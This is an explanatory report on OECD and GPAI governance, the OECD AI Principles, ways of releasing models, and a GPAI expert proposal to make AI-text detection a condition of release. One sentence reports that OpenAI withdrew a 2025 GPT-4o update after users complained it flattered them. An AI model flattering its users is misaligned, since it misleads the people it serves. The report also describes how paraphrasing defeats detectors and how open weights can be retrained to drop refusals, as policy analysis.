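# The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and norms for releasing general-purpose AI models

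## The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and what releasing a model means

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that gathers statistics, analyses policy and writes standards for its 38 member countries and others that choose to follow them. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a group of 46 countries and the European Union that has worked through the OECD since July 2024. Both produce guidance for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The guidance covers what a developer should test, disclose and prepare when it releases such a model. Neither organisation can order a developer to follow the guidance, delay a model or withdraw one. Any influence they have on a release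 comes through companies that choose to cooperate and governments that turn the guidance into law.

### How the OECD works

The OECD has grown from 20 founding countries in 1960 to 38 members. Most are wealthy democracies in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region, but Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Türkiye also belong (OECD, 2026). The OECD is negotiating membership with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand. In November 2026, Romania's prime minister was still promising to join "as soon as possible", according to ACTMedia's *PM Niculescu* (2026).

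Member governments run the organisation through a Council, on which each country has one representative and the European Union has another. The Council decides by consensus, so a majority cannot outvote a reluctant member. It appoints a Secretary-General for a five-year term to chair its meetings and head the staff. Most of the detailed work happens in committees, working parties and expert groups, of which the OECD counts more than 300. National officials meet there to discuss a subject, and a secretariat of more than 3,500 economists, lawyers, scientists and other specialists prepares the papers. Members fund the organisation, mostly through assessed contributions, and agree on its programme of work and budget every two years.

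According to its own timeline, the OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017, then convened an expert group to outline a set of principles. The Council adopted the result in May 2019 as the OECD AI Principles. They are a Recommendation, which carries political weight but is not legally binding. A standing network of outside experts followed in 2020, and in March 2022 the OECD set up its first official body of government delegates on AI, the Working Party on AI Governance.

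### GPAI from 2018 to the merger

Canada and France favoured a more independent body. On 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Canada, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The name echoed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess climate research for governments. Under Trudeau's proposed mandate, the new panel would produce reports and assessments at its members' request and use them to guide AI policy. By May 2019, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the European Union had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

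In Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), Andrew Wyckoff, a former director of science, technology and innovation at the OECD, writes that every G7 member except the United States backed the panel when leaders met at Biarritz in 2019. The United States changed its position in 2020, by his account partly to shape the body from inside and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The name changed because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The administration also favoured a secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as the foundation.

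Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI on 15 June 2020. Their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set up four working groups of experts, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD would host the secretariat, and centres of expertise in Montréal and Paris would give the working groups administrative and research support. A third centre, in Tokyo, joined later.

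GPAI's membership nearly doubled in four years, to 29, which Wyckoff considers its clearest success. He judges the rest harshly. Because the Montréal and Paris centres oversaw the working groups, the other members felt that two countries controlled the substance of the work. This arrangement also made it hard to raise money, since governments find it nearly impossible to pay for another government's research centre. The founders had also told prospective members to expect small or voluntary contributions. Staff turnover was another problem. Wyckoff thinks a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

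He gives most weight to a disagreement about what GPAI was for. Experts joined believing they would help make AI policy. Several governments, including the American one, insisted that policy belonged to officials with formal mandates at places like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that anyone used. The founding texts partly support this account. The panel's proposed mandate had been to guide policy through analysis, whereas the founders of 2020 promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. But he may not be impartial, since he is a former OECD director explaining why GPAI needed the OECD.

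The immediate cause of the merger was that GPAI needed a new arrangement for its secretariat. An agreement between Canada, France and the OECD to host the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and GPAI's members could not agree on a replacement. They extended the agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and asked a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a solution. According to the concept note that GPAI (2024) drew up for the merger, the group proposed that GPAI either keep its existing structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or combine with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. The members chose the second option in March 2024, and the OECD and GPAI announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

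The merger was meant to reduce duplication and cost as well as give GPAI an institutional home. Both organisations had been running expert networks on overlapping subjects, and keeping a hosted secretariat alongside the OECD's own required two sets of administrators. The OECD now provides GPAI's staff and pays for most of the secretariat from its core budget. Members that do not already contribute to that budget pay €20,000 a year, compared with €54,000 under the old system, according to the note. Eight of today's members are outside the OECD, so their fees total about €160,000 a year, a small fraction of what Wyckoff thinks such a body needs.

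Two months after the announcement, Wyckoff predicted that the merger would resolve all three problems. GPAI's ministers declared it a success in February 2026, but they are not neutral judges.

### How GPAI decides, and who belongs

The Plenary, in which every member government has a seat, is the most important body in the merged partnership. It meets at least twice a year, approves the programme of work and the publications, and admits new members. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's business but cannot make decisions. The GPAI Council, a meeting of ministers, sits above both, gives general direction and endorses what the Plenary has done. OECD members have no privileges over other members in any of these bodies.

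Companies, trade unions, civil society groups and technical specialists attend the Plenary as observers. They can argue for a position, but only governments decide, and they do so by consensus. Any member government, from Malta to the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can therefore hold up a text it dislikes. An adopted text has the assent of a wide range of governments, but the need for consensus also favours wording that no government strongly objects to. This can leave a text vague about when a developer should hold a model back.

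At the merger, the partnership had 44 member countries: the 38 in the OECD plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46. The European Union also takes part, but the OECD does not include it in the country count. To join, a government must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, show that it promotes responsible AI at home and abroad, and be able to nominate competent experts, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Every existing member must then agree.

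China belongs to neither organisation, although Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba develop general-purpose AI models that people use all over the world. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported that China was among the 88 countries that adopted a New Delhi Declaration at the summit in February 2026. GPAI's ministers met in the city that same week, but the summit's declaration is separate from GPAI's own two New Delhi declarations, from 2023 and 2024. By endorsing the summit's declaration, China took on no commitment to GPAI or the OECD.

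The ministers' projects for the partnership in 2026 include better data on computing capacity and investment, a policy toolkit for governments, a study of AI in agriculture, and continued analysis of AI agents. Of the projects in the GPAI (2026) summary, the most closely related to model release is a plan to widen participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which developers publicly describe how they manage risk.

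GPAI here always means the Global Partnership on AI. In writing about European Union law, it usually stands for "general-purpose AI". The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a "GPAI code of practice" is a European document with no connection to the partnership.

### What a developer can take back

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which software uses to turn an input into an output. Releasing a model means making it available outside the organisation that built it, which a developer can do without handing over the file. Who holds a copy mainly determines what the developer can change or withdraw afterwards.

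Before release, staff use the model on machines that the company controls, and the company can retrain, restrict or delete it without customers noticing. Internal use still carries risks, because an employee can misuse the model and an intruder can steal its weights. Advice that applies only once a model is released comes too late to prevent misuse or theft at this stage.

The first outsiders to get access to a model are often selected partners, such as safety testers, a government agency or a few large customers. They normally use it under a contract, through accounts on the developer's system. The developer knows who they are and can close an account in minutes. It loses that control if it gives partners the weights. Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put them online for anyone to download.

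Any customer who accepts the terms of a paid interface, usually called an API, can connect software to the model. The customer's program sends a request to the developer's servers and receives the model's answer. Since the model never leaves those servers, the developer can filter requests, limit their number, cut off a customer, replace the model with a corrected version or retire it. The developer cannot recall answers already delivered, including any that a competitor has used as training material. If the developer retires the model, customers' products that depend on it stop working.

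The developer of a consumer product such as a chatbot can adjust still more. It can rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, set age limits, or switch off a feature such as web browsing. It can also make changes very quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days after users complained that it flattered them. Withdrawing a popular model is harder, even when the developer has the technical means, because customers may object. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu that August but soon restored it for paying users, who had protested.

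Open-weight models are models whose weights the developer has posted for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run them without asking the developer's permission or leaving it a record. Users can also train them further, including to stop them refusing dangerous requests, at a small fraction of the original cost. The developer can delete its own download page, publish a safer version and keep its next model closed, but it cannot repair, monitor or switch off the copies that people already have. A licence may forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find the offender and go to court. Developers vary in how much else they publish with the weights, such as training data or code.

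One model can be available in several of these forms at once. Developers also widen access in steps, with checks in between, which is known as staged release. The order matters because posting the weights is the one step that nobody can reverse. Guidance to monitor a model after launch and correct problems is practical for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a company that posts the weights has to do nearly all of its checking beforehand.

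### Who stands behind a document

Publications from the OECD and GPAI can look similar but differ greatly in authority. Texts that governments have adopted carry the most. Since 1961 the OECD's members have developed more than 500 legal instruments in five categories. The strongest are Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain. The AI Principles are a Recommendation, which ranks lower but still expresses a common position of governments. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists four declarations adopted by GPAI's ministers between November 2022 and December 2024. The OECD may print explanatory material in the same booklet as an adopted text. Such additions need not reflect the official views of member countries, according to the standard notice that appears, for instance, at the front of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of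 Privacy*.

The secretariat also produces analysis, including reports, frameworks and guidance papers. For a GPAI paper, staff write an outline with help from experts, take it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comments, and then draft the full text. The Plenary must approve and declassify that text before it can appear with the GPAI and OECD logos. Approval means that governments were content to see the work published, but it does not commit them or any company to follow the paper's recommendations.

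Experts also publish their own reports. GPAI's expert community has over 500 members from companies, universities, civil society and government, and some of their projects fall outside the official programme. Under the merger plan, such projects carry a related but distinct brand and get no money from the partnership's budget. Member governments have three weeks to comment on a proposed project. The resulting report can be better informed or bolder than an official one, but it represents its authors' views.

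A disclaimer does not always show whether a document has official backing, so it is safer to check who approved the text. Blog posts and papers on the OECD's AI website often carry a notice that the opinions are solely those of the authors. The same notice appears on the web page for the merger plan, the OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), even though GPAI's Executive Council had discussed the plan at three meetings and formally approved it.

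## How the OECD AI Principles work and whom they bind

The OECD AI Principles consist of five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI and five recommendations for governments. The OECD Council adopted them in May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and nothing in them is specific to general-purpose AI models. They are relevant to model release because a few clauses cover transparency, safety and accountability, and because lawmakers have since copied the principles' definitions.

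### From an expert group to 46 governments

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group. Its more than 50 members came from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and technical bodies, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's paper into a draft and approved it in mid-March. Ministers adopted it in the Council on 22 May, according to the background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The process took a year, which is quick given that any member government could have blocked the text.

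A government outside the OECD can formally accept, or "adhere to", the Recommendation. By December 2023, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine had done so, bringing the number of Adherents to 46, including the 38 OECD members. GPAI also happens to have 46 member countries today, but Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine, for instance, adhere to the Principles without belonging to GPAI.

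At Osaka in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, whose members include China, Russia and India, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's. China has therefore endorsed much of the OECD's original language, but this did not make it an adherent to the OECD's principles. It made no commitment to the OECD and gained no say in later revisions, and the G20's 2019 text lacks what the OECD added in 2024.

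### Decisions, treaties and Recommendations

The OECD has stronger instruments than a Recommendation, including binding Decisions and treaties. One Decision obliges governments to run offices that hear complaints about multinational companies. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires the states that are party to it to make bribing foreign officials a crime, so a company that pays such bribes can face prosecution at home. There is also a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe, an organisation that works on human rights and democracy, opened for signature in September 2024. The OECD took part in the negotiations, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024).

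The OECD expects Adherents to "do their best" to carry out a Recommendation, but an Adherent that does nothing breaks no law. Other governments can ask it difficult questions in committee but cannot impose a penalty.

The Recommendation applies less directly to companies than to governments, since only governments can adhere to it. The Council addresses companies in one sentence, which "calls on all AI actors" to implement the principles according to their roles. "AI actors" covers everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life, including developers of language models. But developers have never accepted the call, are not required to report to the OECD on their response and face no sanction for ignoring it. The entry *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, accordingly lists the Recommendation as applying mainly to governments.

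Governments agree to "promote and implement" the Principles, and they choose how. A government can pass a law, set conditions for the AI it buys, publish advice or do very little. The Principles will affect a developer that has not adopted them voluntarily only when a government passes a law or sets purchasing conditions.

### What the Principles ask of a developer before release

Suppose that a company has finished training a large language model and is about to release it.

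Under the principle on transparency, the company should provide "meaningful information" about the model, including its "capabilities and limitations". Most large developers would point to a system card, which they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The company should also make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. Where "feasible and useful", it should explain in plain language which data and factors led to an output, and it should give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. These last two requests suit a system that scores loan applications better than a language model, whose developer can seldom trace an answer back to particular training documents. When the developer cannot, the word "feasible" excuses it. The principle sets no minimum for the other information, so a developer could claim to follow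 it with a system card of two pages or two hundred.

The principle on robustness, security and safety bears most directly on whether to release a model at all. Systems should work appropriately under "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" and should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. A developer therefore has to consider what hostile users will attempt as well as what customers want. People routinely try to talk chatbots out of their refusals, which makes this misuse foreseeable. If the developer plans to post the weights, it is just as foreseeable that somebody will retrain the model to stop refusing. The principle on human rights and democratic values also calls for safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse.

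But the Council did not say which dangers to test for, or when a risk becomes unreasonable. National laws on dangerous products often use equally vague terms, which work because courts apply them case by case until companies know roughly what to expect. No court or OECD body does this for the Principles.

Accountability mostly means keeping records and managing risk. Developers should ensure "traceability" for datasets, processes and decisions, so that somebody can later analyse what a system did and answer questions about it. For a release, this would mean recording the training data, the test results, and who approved the launch and why. Developers should also manage risk systematically in every phase of the system's life, working with suppliers and users. The OECD lists testing and making a system available among these phases, but adds that they are "not necessarily sequential". A developer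 that launched a model first and tested it afterwards would therefore break no express rule about the order, though it would find this hard to reconcile with the safety principle.

### What governments changed in 2024

The Council had asked for a review after five years. In it, the OECD (2024) found the Principles "fit for purpose overall" but proposed changes, and ministers adopted a revised text on 3 May 2024. Several of the changes concern release. In 2019, governments had asked developers only to foster a "general understanding" of AI systems; the reference to capabilities and limitations and the clause on misuse are new. Governments also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle because both apply to every kind of risk. They named some risks for the first time, including infringement of intellectual property and labour rights, and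 asked for measures to protect the integrity of information where technically feasible.

Under the most pointed addition, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD traces the idea to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held in November 2023. Governments agreed on the clause only six months later.

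A company that runs its model on its own servers can satisfy the clause fairly easily. The clause doesn't specify who must be able to intervene, so it is unclear whether a company that posts the weights complies. If the developer must be able to intervene, the clause nearly rules out open-weight models, because the developer can't control other people's copies. If it is enough that each operator can switch off its own copy, almost any open-weight release complies. The second reading is probably the one governments could agree on, because France, the United States and other members have companies that release open-weight models.

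The next full report is due within five years of the revision, so by May 2029, and later ones at least every ten years. The Council can amend the text sooner, as it did in November 2023 when it rewrote the definition of an AI system.

### How the definition entered the law

A non-binding text can acquire legal force when a legislature copies it into law. The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest example because readers can compare the versions directly. The last column of the table gives the EU AI Act's wording, from the European Commission's *Article 3*.

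| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What the system does | makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | same as OECD, 2023 |
| Kinds of output | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | same as OECD, 2023 |
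| Environments it can influence | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | systems "vary in their levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" |
| Change after deployment | not mentioned | systems vary in "adaptiveness" | "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

Language models were one reason the OECD rewrote the definition. As it explained in *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, nobody explicitly programs the objectives of a model like ChatGPT. The model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly through training on people's ratings of its answers, so "human-defined" described them poorly. Adding "content" made clear that the Recommendation covers systems that generate text, images or video.

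The other reason was that the EU and Japan were writing rules on AI. OECD countries decided to update the definition urgently, ahead of the full review, partly so that those rules would match it. The EU's first proposal, in April 2021, had already defined AI systems in line with the OECD's work, according to a history of AI definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues. The OECD Council adopted the new wording on 8 November 2023, and the EU's negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act a month later. The Act's definition stays close to the work of international organisations to provide legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance, according to the preamble (European Commission, *Recital 12*). The OECD's definition is not binding, but its wording now helps determine whether a company is subject to the Act, which carries heavy fines.

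The EU's copy differs in keeping the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) then treat some autonomy as a necessary condition for counting as an AI system, whereas the OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy.

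The EU also narrowed the definition. Its lawmakers stated in the preamble that the definition should not cover simpler traditional software or systems that only execute rules written by people. The guidelines exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, two long-established statistical methods, from the Act on similar grounds. The OECD's definition contains no such exclusions, so a program could be an AI system under that definition but not under the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. But the Commission's officials cite the OECD's explanatory memorandum when they describe the phases of a system's life, which gives the OECD some influence over how they interpret the law as well as over its wording.

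Other rule-makers have also borrowed from the OECD. The OECD reports that the Council of Europe's convention uses the 2023 definition, along with the OECD's revised description of an AI system's lifecycle. That description had changed partly because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was using a simpler version, so the OECD borrows from others as well. Britain and Israel based non-binding principles for their regulators on the OECD's. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines an AI model in words very close to the OECD's, although California cannot adhere to OECD instruments.

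Every version of the definition covers a chatbot built on a language model, so the differences between versions matter mainly for simpler software. The definition does not determine when a developer may release a language model. The EU's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models rest on a separate definition, which EU lawmakers had to develop themselves after ChatGPT appeared.

### How the OECD measures what governments do

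Evidence that Adherents carry out the Principles comes mainly from the Adherents themselves. Twice a year the OECD invites national officials to report their AI policies to an online database. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which the Adherents and the European Union had reported 850. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017.

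These figures show that governments have been active, but not that the Principles caused the activity or that developers behave differently. For all ten principles and recommendations, the OECD concluded in nearly the same words that "evidence indicates progress". Its examples for the safety principle are impact assessments for software that public agencies use, a national data dictionary in Türkiye, American policy on federal data, and laws on self-driving cars. None concerns the release of a language model. There is also little evidence of governments' views on advanced AI, since the chart of the risks that worry them most is based on seven responses.

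Some Adherents asked for better monitoring, including benchmarks. The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) released on 19 February, partly meets this request. It combines 28 indicators into a composite measure with five components, one for each of the five recommendations to governments: research and development, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. An expert group helped design it over two years. So far it covers only OECD members. The OECD updates the Index annually but advises caution in comparing years, because the data and indicators may change. It does not intend the Index as a country ranking or an absolute measure of implementation.

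For model release, the Index's choice of components matters more than these cautions. Its components follow the recommendations to governments, and none covers the five principles that developers are supposed to apply. A country could therefore score well even if a company based there released models with hardly any testing.

### Whether the words are too general to matter

Critics of texts like the Principles object that governments reach consensus by using wording too general to settle anything. A hypothetical hard case supports them. A developer is deciding whether to post a model's weights. Its tests show that the model refuses to help with dangerous work on pathogens, but that a little retraining removes the refusals. One reader of the Principles would say the developer may not post the weights, because the misuse is foreseeable, the harm could be very great and nobody can decommission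 the copies. Another would say it may, because existing models offer similar help, so the added risk is reasonable, and because each operator can shut down its own copy. Both can quote the text accurately, so the developer must decide for itself, as it would have without the Principles.

The qualifying phrases make this worse. Some form of "consistent with the state of the art" appears four times in the principles on human rights, transparency and accountability, and "as appropriate" softens the clause on overriding and decommissioning. Such phrases keep a text from going out of date and allow a small company to do less than a large one, but they also let a government sign without knowing what it will have to require of its own companies.

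Some adherents told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such "high-level and wide-ranging" principles into practical measures. Several thought that the Principles could not deal with AI's risks without regulation, and one wanted more work on whether they are effective against the risks of frontier (the most advanced) systems. The OECD has responded with more detailed material, including an online toolkit for policymakers, which Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes, and due diligence guidance for companies, both of which are voluntary, like the Principles.

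The OECD can answer the objection where definitions are concerned. Governments need a definition before they can regulate, and if they all use the same one, their rules can work together across borders. A shared definition also spares developers from having to work out separately in each country whether their product counts as AI. The spread of the 2023 wording is good evidence for this argument, and a more specific text might have attracted far fewer governments. But the argument is much stronger for definitions than for duties. "AI system" now means nearly the same thing in Brussels and Sacramento, while "unreasonable risk" has no agreed meaning, so two governments could cite the same principle and set incompatible conditions for the same model. A rule can hold back a release only if it names something an outsider can check, such as a test the model must pass or a tool the developer must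 supply with it, and the Principles contain no such condition.

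## The proposal to make AI-text detection a condition of release

In July 2023 a group of GPAI experts proposed a condition of release that outsiders could check. Before releasing a new state-of-the-art model, a developer would have to demonstrate a detection mechanism, a tool that reliably recognises the model's output. After release, anyone could use the tool for free to find out whether the model had written all or part of a text. In *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) wanted legislators to make this compulsory because they did not expect every company to do it voluntarily. "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose AI model.

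The paper has sixteen authors. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook, belonged to GPAI's working group on responsible AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, took part as an invited specialist. The working group agreed to publish the paper with a notice that it reflected the personal opinions of the people involved. The OECD posted it on its website in May 2025 with a similar disclaimer, but neither organisation adopted the proposal.

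The experts' reasons were mostly practical. Teachers need to know whether a student wrote an essay, social media companies want to spot disinformation campaigns, and police have to deal with automated phishing. Developers want to keep machine-written text out of their training data because indiscriminate training on it makes models worse. The July paper also asserted a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced what one reads. The version revised that October, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), relied less on that right and compared detection to food labelling. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but for some products their need is strong enough to justify requiring producers to tell them. This argument is easier to defend because a legislator can accept it for schools or elections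 without accepting it everywhere.

The proposal puts the burden of detection on developers because its proponents expect that, as models get better at imitating people, outsiders will find it harder to identify AI writing from the text alone. A reliable detector would then need help from whoever runs the model, who can hide a signal in the text or keep a copy of it.

### How the three methods work

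A statistical classifier works from the text alone. Engineers train it on human and model writing to detect differences, such as how predictable each word is, and choose a score above which it flags a text. One variant, DetectGPT, needs no training examples. It compares a passage's probability under the model with that of many slightly altered copies. A passage the model wrote usually scores well above its copies, while the gap for human writing tends to be smaller. Paraphrasing works against classifiers because it changes the wording they measure. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing program that cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70% to 5%, at a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts.

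A watermark is a pattern that the developer's software leaves in the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking at random among the likely candidates. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 and the GPAI experts cite, the software uses a key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a new green list and red list at every step, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. Anyone with the key can redo the divisions and count the green tokens in a text.

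If the two lists are equally long, about half the tokens in a human text will be green by chance. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the detector calculates z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4), the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds what chance would produce. If 140 of a text's 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, and fewer than one human text in a hundred million would score that high. If paraphrasing lowers the count to 110, z falls to 1.4. About one human text in eleven would score that high, so the result is only weak evidence that a model produced the text.

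A developer can also log everything its model writes and have the detector search the log, much as a plagiarism checker searches published work. Paraphrasing is less effective against a log, because the search can match meaning as well as wording. Krishna and colleagues detected between 80% and 97% of paraphrased passages with a log of 15 million passages, while wrongly matching 1% of human-written passages. Knott and colleagues thought logging deserved more attention, though they expected people to find ways around it eventually. Logging reduces users' privacy, since the developer must keep what they generated. It also cannot cover an open-weight model, because the developer never sees what people generate on their own machines.

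The experts wanted the law to let each developer choose a detection method and require the developer to show that it worked against the attacks known at the time.

### GPT-2 as a precedent

The proposal's precedent was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI developed in 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to flood the internet with fake text, so it released the model in stages: a small version in February, a larger one in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and several outside partners studied how people might misuse the model and whether anyone could recognise its text.

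Human judges were bad at detecting AI-generated text, especially when someone had picked the most convincing samples. Trained classifiers did better. According to Knott and colleagues, the classifiers' accuracy fell as low as 74% on text from full versions of GPT-2 that researchers had customised for a particular subject, but reached about 95% on texts of around 200 words.

The experts read the GPT-2 release as implicitly dependent on a working detector. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, as they partly admit, because OpenAI never said it would have withheld GPT-2 without one, and it doubted that automatic detection would remain feasible as models improved. Its later experience supports that doubt. In January 2023 OpenAI released a public classifier for AI-written text, which in its tests caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew the classifier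 for low accuracy in July 2023, the month the GPAI paper came out.

Even a detector that is right 95% of the time can wrongly accuse many students. Suppose that a university checks 1,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 100, and that the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. It flags 95 of the machine-written essays, but also 45 of the 900 human-written ones, so nearly a third of its 140 flags are false. The table repeats the calculation for OpenAI's withdrawn classifier and for a hypothetical detector that flags only 1% of human essays.

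| Detector | Machine-written essays flagged, of 100 | Human essays flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| OpenAI's classifier of 2023 | 26 | 81 | 76% |
| Catches 95%, flags 1% of human essays | 95 | 9 | 9% |

The result also depends on how common cheating is. If a machine wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the 95% detector would flag 19 of them and 49 honest ones. A watermark has an advantage because the developer can calculate how often human text would reach a given score by chance and set the threshold accordingly. With a classifier, the developer has to estimate the error rate from samples of human writing, which may not resemble the essays in question.

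### Questions the experts left open

In July the experts limited their rule to state-of-the-art models but did not define the term, and they left open whether small companies, universities and government laboratories should have to comply. The limit would have left a gap, since older models can also write effective spam. By October they wanted the rule to cover any such model intended for public use. They suggested judging models by how realistic their output is, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. A company that builds a product on another developer's model could rely on that developer's detector. The experts still had not decided whether the rule should apply to models already in use.

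The proposal also sets no minimum accuracy. Officials would choose acceptable error rates and revise them as the technology changed, but developers would have to test their detectors on text not used in training. This leaves the most important decision to the officials. If they demanded near-perfect results on short or paraphrased texts, no developer could release a model, and if they set a lax standard, every developer could.

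Each detector would recognise only one developer's output, so a negative result would not show that a person wrote the text. Users would need a service that queries all the common detectors at once. The experts suggested that a company, a non-profit organisation or an international regulator could run it.

Many texts have both human and machine authors. In October the experts proposed that a detector classify a document as human-written if the machine's suggestions are sparse and as AI-generated if they are dense, but they did not specify a threshold.

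Open-weight models are harder still, because anyone who runs the model can delete the code that adds the watermark. According to the October version, most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones. If the original developers complied and their licences required the same of anyone who modified the model, much of the field might comply too. Developers could also disguise the watermarking code to make it harder to remove. By 2024 the group wanted regulation to stop developers from releasing the weights of new frontier models. Better detection seems a weak reason for such a drastic rule, especially since people could keep using the open models they already have.

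The experts imagined enforcing the rule through national laws based on an international agreement, which they admitted would be difficult to reach. Regulators can easily find a large company or a widely used model. But state-backed propagandists would ignore the law and could run models privately, so the rule would work least well against some of the people it was meant to expose.

### Who should use the detectors

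A year later, in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), the group assumed that reliable detectors would at least sometimes exist and asked who should have to use them. The group expected schools and many businesses to use them to protect their reputations, and proposed new duties for companies that spread content to the public.

Newspapers and broadcasters should check everything they publish for AI-generated content and label it, even if an editor has reviewed it, since reviewers may trust a machine too readily. Social media companies have less to lose from a reputation for unreliability, so the law should require them to scan every post and label the AI-generated ones. They should also show fewer posts from accounts that publish AI-generated material in bulk for advertising money, and let users opt out of seeing AI-generated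 posts. Search engines should withhold websites that don't disclose large amounts of AI content. Social media and search companies would report how much AI content they find.

The group anticipated an objection based on freedom of expression. It replied that if Joe posts something a machine wrote from scratch, Joe did not express it, so labelling or demoting it may not restrict his speech. This isn't very convincing, because people also express themselves by choosing what to share. The group did acknowledge that both writing and posting can involve more or less human effort.

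False positives are a bigger problem. A platform that scans 100 million human-written posts a day with a 1% false-positive rate would mislabel a million of them as AI-generated. Knott and colleagues therefore wanted detectors to minimise false positives above all, and wanted someone to check whether false positives affect some demographic groups more than others.

### What the EU and China made compulsory

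The Hiroshima code asks developers for ways to trace AI-generated content, but it is voluntary. The EU's AI Act comes closer to what the GPAI experts wanted. Under Article 50, companies that provide systems generating text, images, audio or video must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing.

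The group believes that its proposal influenced these rules. The European Parliament adopted its first amendment on the subject on 14 June 2023, shortly before the paper's publication, so the published version cannot have prompted it. But that amendment covered only transparency, and the requirement that output be detectable came later. At least one of the experts, Dino Pedreschi, also had a direct role afterwards. He co-led the GPAI project and was later a vice-chair of the working group that wrote the providers' section of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

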